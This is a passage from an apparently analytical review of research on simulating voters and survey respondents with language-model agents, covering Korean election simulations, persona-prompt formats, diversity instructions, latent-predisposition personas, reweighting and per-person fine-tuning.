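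Under the bare prompt, EXAONE gave Lee about 95%, so the rewrite moved its result by more than 50 points. In both Assembly elections, its moderates also voted progressive more often than Qwen3's did. EXAONE is therefore not simply a conservative model. One possible explanation is that an instruction to treat both sides fairly leaves the model close to indifferent, so that small differences in how it reads the candidates' descriptions tip most of the moderates the same way. Rerunning the vote with the same agents and the candidates' order reversed would show how close to indifferent they are.

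The local elections of 2022 show a similar spread. The People Power Party won 12 of the 17 races for mayor or governor. Llama 3.1 gave it 3, Qwen3 gave it 5, DeepSeek-R1 gave it 10 and EXAONE gave it 12. EXAONE got two provinces wrong, but its total was still correct because the errors were in opposite directions.

Kang recommends averaging several models, which can cancel opposite errors. The average of Qwen3 and EXAONE for 2025 is 51.5% for Lee and 48.6% for Kim, which Kang calls within 2.1 points of the result. Lee's share is that close, but Kim's is 7 points too high. Over five elections, the average of all four models had a mean error of 6.1 points, only slightly better than Qwen3 alone at 6.5. The method depends on the models erring in opposite directions, but three of the four overestimated Lee in 2025. Adding more models with the same lean would make the wrong answer look better supported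 without correcting it.

### The candidate who vanished

The rewritten prompt helped least with the five-candidate election of 2017. In Qwen3's simulation, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo got 0.9% of the vote, compared with his actual 21.4%, and the progressive winner, Moon Jae-in, got 71.3%, compared with his actual 41.1%.

To find out why, Kang searched the agents' written reasons for Ahn's name. Only 0.7% of EXAONE agents mentioned Ahn, but 97% of those voted for Ahn. Among Qwen3 agents, 10.6% mentioned Ahn, and only 7% of those voted for Ahn. Kang concludes that EXAONE overlooks the candidate, whereas Qwen3 considers Ahn and then returns to the two main parties. The evidence for this difference is weak because agents write only two or three sentences. A model that usually discusses only the candidate it has chosen would produce EXAONE's figures regardless of whom it had considered.

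Kang then rewrote the description of the election for Qwen3. The new version put Ahn first in the list, described Ahn's pledges in as much detail as those of the two main candidates, and presented the race as a three-way contest, which matched polls at the time.

| Candidate | Real vote | Original description | New description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Jae-in | 41.1% | 71.2% | 52.7% |
| Hong Joon-pyo (conservative) | 24.0% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
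| Ahn Cheol-soo | 21.4% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Yoo Seung-min | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Sim Sang-jeong | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The average error fell from 13.3 points to 5.1 by Kang's figures, or 5.4 by the shares in the table. Ahn's gain came almost entirely from Moon. Assuming Moon kept all the progressive agents, the share of moderates voting for him fell from 95% to about 56%, although their descriptions did not change. A moderate-to-progressive rate therefore depends on the election briefing as well as the model's lean.

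This rewrite also changed several things at once. The order of the candidates alone might explain part of the effect, as suggested by the FlockVote agent who switched candidates when the answer form listed them in a different order. Kang stresses that the new description used only information that was public before election day. But someone still had to decide that Ahn deserved a prominent place and Yoo did not, and Yoo's share fell to zero. Before a real election, that decision would have to be based on polls, so part of the simulation's result would come from the method it is supposed to replace.

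Models can also give third candidates too many votes. When Kang added Lee Jun-seok to the 2025 ballot, Llama gave Lee 13.8%, EXAONE 25.0% and DeepSeek 31.8%, compared with 8.3% in the real election. Kang suggests that the models had learned about Lee's public profile, but a similar explanation, based on knowledge from after the election, was given for why Ahn got too few votes. Since this kind of explanation fits both errors equally well, it doesn't predict whether a model will give a third candidate too many votes or too few.

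The word "moderate" may also be too crude for such candidates. *Ideological Cleavages and Voter Choice*, a study of the 2025 presidential election, found that Lee Jun-seok's voters clustered in the centre on economic and security issues but were clearly conservative on social and cultural ones. Kang's moderates typically score near the middle on both sets of issues, so few of them resemble these voters.

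Naming real candidates corrected the predicted winner of the 2024 Assembly election. When Kang replaced the party labels with the actual candidates in 244 districts, Qwen3 put the Democrats ahead by 124 seats to 118. The real result was 155 to 86, and the simulation called only two thirds of the districts correctly.

### Interviews, names and life stories

Other researchers have changed how the prompt introduces a person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of persona prompt on five open models. Some prompts addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some described the persona in the third person, and others presented an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about itself. The prompts conveyed race and gender through ordinary words, form-like categories, or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

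When the models wrote self-descriptions, prompts that used an interview format or a name reduced stereotyped language. Names also almost eliminated some models' tendency to switch to Spanish when the prompt described a persona as Hispanic. The benefits for survey answers were smaller. On 100 questions from Pew surveys, the distance between the best model's answers and those of real Americans in the same group was about 0.14 with most prompts and 0.12 with the interview format, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Adding a name to the interview format removed this improvement.

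Two of the larger models gave answers that were further from real people's than random answers were. Lutz and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option. It was good at identifying each group's majority opinion, but almost nobody in its simulated groups dissented. Changing how the prompt introduces the persona can do little to correct this.

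The study covers race and gender, so its results may not carry over to politics. For example, a surname that suggests a person's ethnicity doesn't show whether they are a swing voter. The interview format seems more promising because a transcript could record whom a moderate voted for in the past and why, without telling the agent how to vote now.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used much longer interviews. (The first author is not the Kang of the Korean simulations.) They had base models answer open-ended questions from an oral-history project, producing about 40,000 life stories that averaged 2,500 tokens. A second model rejected replies that contradicted earlier ones or strayed from the interview. The researchers matched the stories to survey respondents by demographics and party, then asked the models how Democrats and Republicans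 see themselves and each other. The answers were up to 87% closer to real people's than those from earlier methods.

Using base models may be important. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning gives chatbots a uniform voice that is often liberal and cautious. That would help explain why the biographies in Li's experiments, which were written by tuned models, pushed simulated electorates to the left. But Kang and colleagues tested Democrats' and Republicans' views of each other, so their results don't show how a life story affects the vote of someone without a party.

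### More variety or more noise

A simpler way to make agents less uniform is to add an instruction to the prompt. Bang and colleagues tested one saying that "real people often hold mixed views", as well as backstories and higher temperatures. On Qwen, these remedies reduced the excess correlation between answers on different issues, but mostly by making each agent answer more randomly.

The evidence comes from the researchers' measure of consistency, called test-retest reliability. It can be written as

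reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within one person's answers).

Random answers raise the last term. The next table gives reliability as a share of the human level, where 1 is a perfect match. Correlation error measures how far the correlations between answers differ from those among real people. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10, so 1.10 is about the best possible score. All results come from the MTurk survey, after Bang and colleagues adjusted the totals within each party to match real ones.

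| Persona | Qwen: correlation error | Qwen: reliability | Gemma: correlation error | Gemma: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and ideology | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.64 | 0.98 |
| The same, at a higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 2.51 | 0.90 |
| With a diversity instruction | 1.52 | 0.44 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| With a backstory in Argyle's style | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.14 | 0.85 |
| With a model-written life story | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0.98 |
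| Latent-predisposition persona | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 1.24 |

All the ordinary methods that Bang and colleagues tried on Qwen produced reliability between 33% and 59% of the human level. In a survey repeated after ten days, 8.1% of people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with 15–18% of answers from Qwen's agents. A campaign that questioned these agents before and after an advertisement would see many answers change for reasons unrelated to the advertisement.

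The problem is less severe on Gemma, where the diversity instruction and the Argyle-style backstory noticeably reduced the correlation error while keeping 85–90% of human reliability. The model seems to determine whether such an instruction adds real variety or only noise.

Noise could also make a biased electorate look moderate. Suppose a model gives a moderate agent 97 to 3 odds of choosing the progressive. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 changes the odds to (97/3)^(1/3), or about 76 to 24. The share of moderates choosing the progressive would fall by 21 points, although the higher temperature adds no information about moderates.

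### Personas with lasting disagreements

Bang and colleagues' own remedy, the latent-predisposition persona, gives each agent lasting differences from its party. It starts from the usual demographic and party profile, to which a program adds three randomly drawn traits:

- political engagement, which is high for 25% of agents, medium for 35% and low for 40%
- the importance of six broad values, such as tradition, security and achievement
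- a departure from the party line on each issue, which is more common among less engaged agents.

For the last trait, the program draws a number z for each issue from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It compares the absolute value of z with two thresholds, 0.4k and 1.2k, where k is 1.6 for medium engagement and 0.6 for low engagement. If the value is below the first threshold, the prompt describes the agent's views as about the same as those of most people who share its politics. If it is between the two, the prompt describes the agent as "somewhat" more liberal or conservative, and if it is above the second, as "noticeably" so.

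At low engagement, the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.72, and an agent's positions follow the party line on about 19% of issues and depart from it noticeably on 47%. At medium engagement, they follow it on 48% and depart noticeably on 5%. Highly engaged agents get no departures, which fits Converse's account of public opinion.

One of the resulting personas is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. Compared with most people who share his politics, he is noticeably more liberal on bank regulation, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and somewhat more conservative on climate. Because these differences are in the prompt, they stay the same every time he answers.

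The program then sharpens the model's answer probabilities, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.15, so that each agent answers consistently. After that, it shifts the answers until the totals for Democrats, independents and Republicans match those of a real survey.

The method worked well on open models. Qwen's agents reached 95% of human reliability, and 7.4% of their answers crossed the midpoint when they were asked again, close to the 8.1% for people. When Bang and colleagues compared all the methods at 90% of human reliability, the new personas had a correlation error of 1.65 on Qwen, against 2.15 for the best alternative. They had the lowest error in the other five combinations of model and survey too. Replacing the traits with invented hobbies and routines gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts don't explain the lower error.

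GPT-6.1-Sol's interface doesn't provide answer probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use sharpening. With this model, the new personas had a lower error when the researchers matched only the overall totals (2.47 against 3.91) but a higher error when they matched totals within each party (2.22 against 1.91).

The new personas also overreacted less to news-style messages about issues such as crime and health care. These messages moved real people's answers by about 0.10 standard deviations. They moved the answers of Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 and those of the new personas by 0.39–0.48, which is still about four to five times the human shift.

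This remedy targets label exaggeration and would probably do little for default filling. Calling a Democrat "more conservative than most people who share your general politics" tells the model to depart from the party line, but independents have no party line, so the model must fill in default views for them. The random departures go left and right equally often, so they spread the agents around those default views without correcting them.

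Sharpening could make default filling worse. If an independent's odds are 55 to 45 for the progressive answer, sharpening raises them to the power 1/0.15, which gives about 79 to 21. The final adjustment corrects the total, but only because it uses real independents' answers to the same question. Bang and colleagues tested opinions, not votes, and no one has yet measured how these personas would affect a simulated election.

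### Correcting the count afterwards

Calibration doesn't need a better prompt, because it leaves each agent's vote alone and changes how much the vote counts. Kang's version learns from errors in past elections. The weight of an agent is proportional to

exp(β[model, orientation] + β[orientation, province]),

where each β is a number that the program learns. If earlier simulations gave the conservatives too few votes in Daegu, for example, it can give conservative agents there more weight.

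Kang trained the reweighting on four elections at a time and tested it on the fifth. Its average error was 5.8 points, compared with 6.1 for a plain average of the four models, but the number of correct winners fell from four to three. Its largest failure was in 2024, when it raised the error from 1.3 points to 4.8. For the 2022 local elections, which were not used in training, reweighting cut the error from 2.3 points to 1.6, but both methods named the wrong winning party.

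The program may not have learned anything about Korean voters. Kang retrained it 100 times with the training elections' results shuffled, then tested each version on the 2020 election. The version trained on the correct results had an error at the 56th percentile, so more than half of the versions trained on shuffled results did better.

Reweighting also can't recover support for a candidate whom almost no agents chose. All agents with the same orientation in the same province get the same weight, so a candidate like Ahn, who got under 1% of the agents' votes almost everywhere, stays near zero. For the 2017 election, the error was 11.8 points with reweighting and 11.7 without it.

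Adjusting for turnout had an even smaller effect. Nearly all the agents vote, whereas about two thirds of real voters took part in the Assembly elections, and older people were more likely to vote. Weighting agents by the turnout of their age group reduced the error in five of eight runs and increased it in three, always by less than one point.

### Training on a person's own answers

The most direct way to reduce a model's guesswork about a person is to train it on that person's views. Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 21 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, using 67 of the respondent's answers, and tested it on 12 of their other answers. They first trained each model on example arguments, then rewarded it whenever its reasoning ended in the respondent's real answer.

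The score was the unweighted average of F1 for "yes", "neutral" and "no". The best model, Magistral 24B, scored 45.4 after training and 19.2 when it was only shown some of the person's answers in the prompt. Random guessing would have scored 33.3. The gain from training was smaller for 18 Swiss candidates, who could answer only yes or no. Training scored 70.7 for them, compared with 66.2 for prompting and 50 for guessing.

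Neutral answers were the hardest to predict, and accuracy fell as respondents gave more of them. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that "neutral" covers several behaviours, such as being unsure and avoiding a commitment. When they removed the neutral answers, the models predicted respondents in the centre almost as well as those on the left, but still did worse for those on the right.

Moderates therefore seem hard to simulate partly because neutral answers leave out information, and training on more of these answers may not supply it. Training also takes far more effort than writing a new prompt. Each person must answer dozens of questions and then gets a separately trained model, so Kang's electorate would need 5,000 models.
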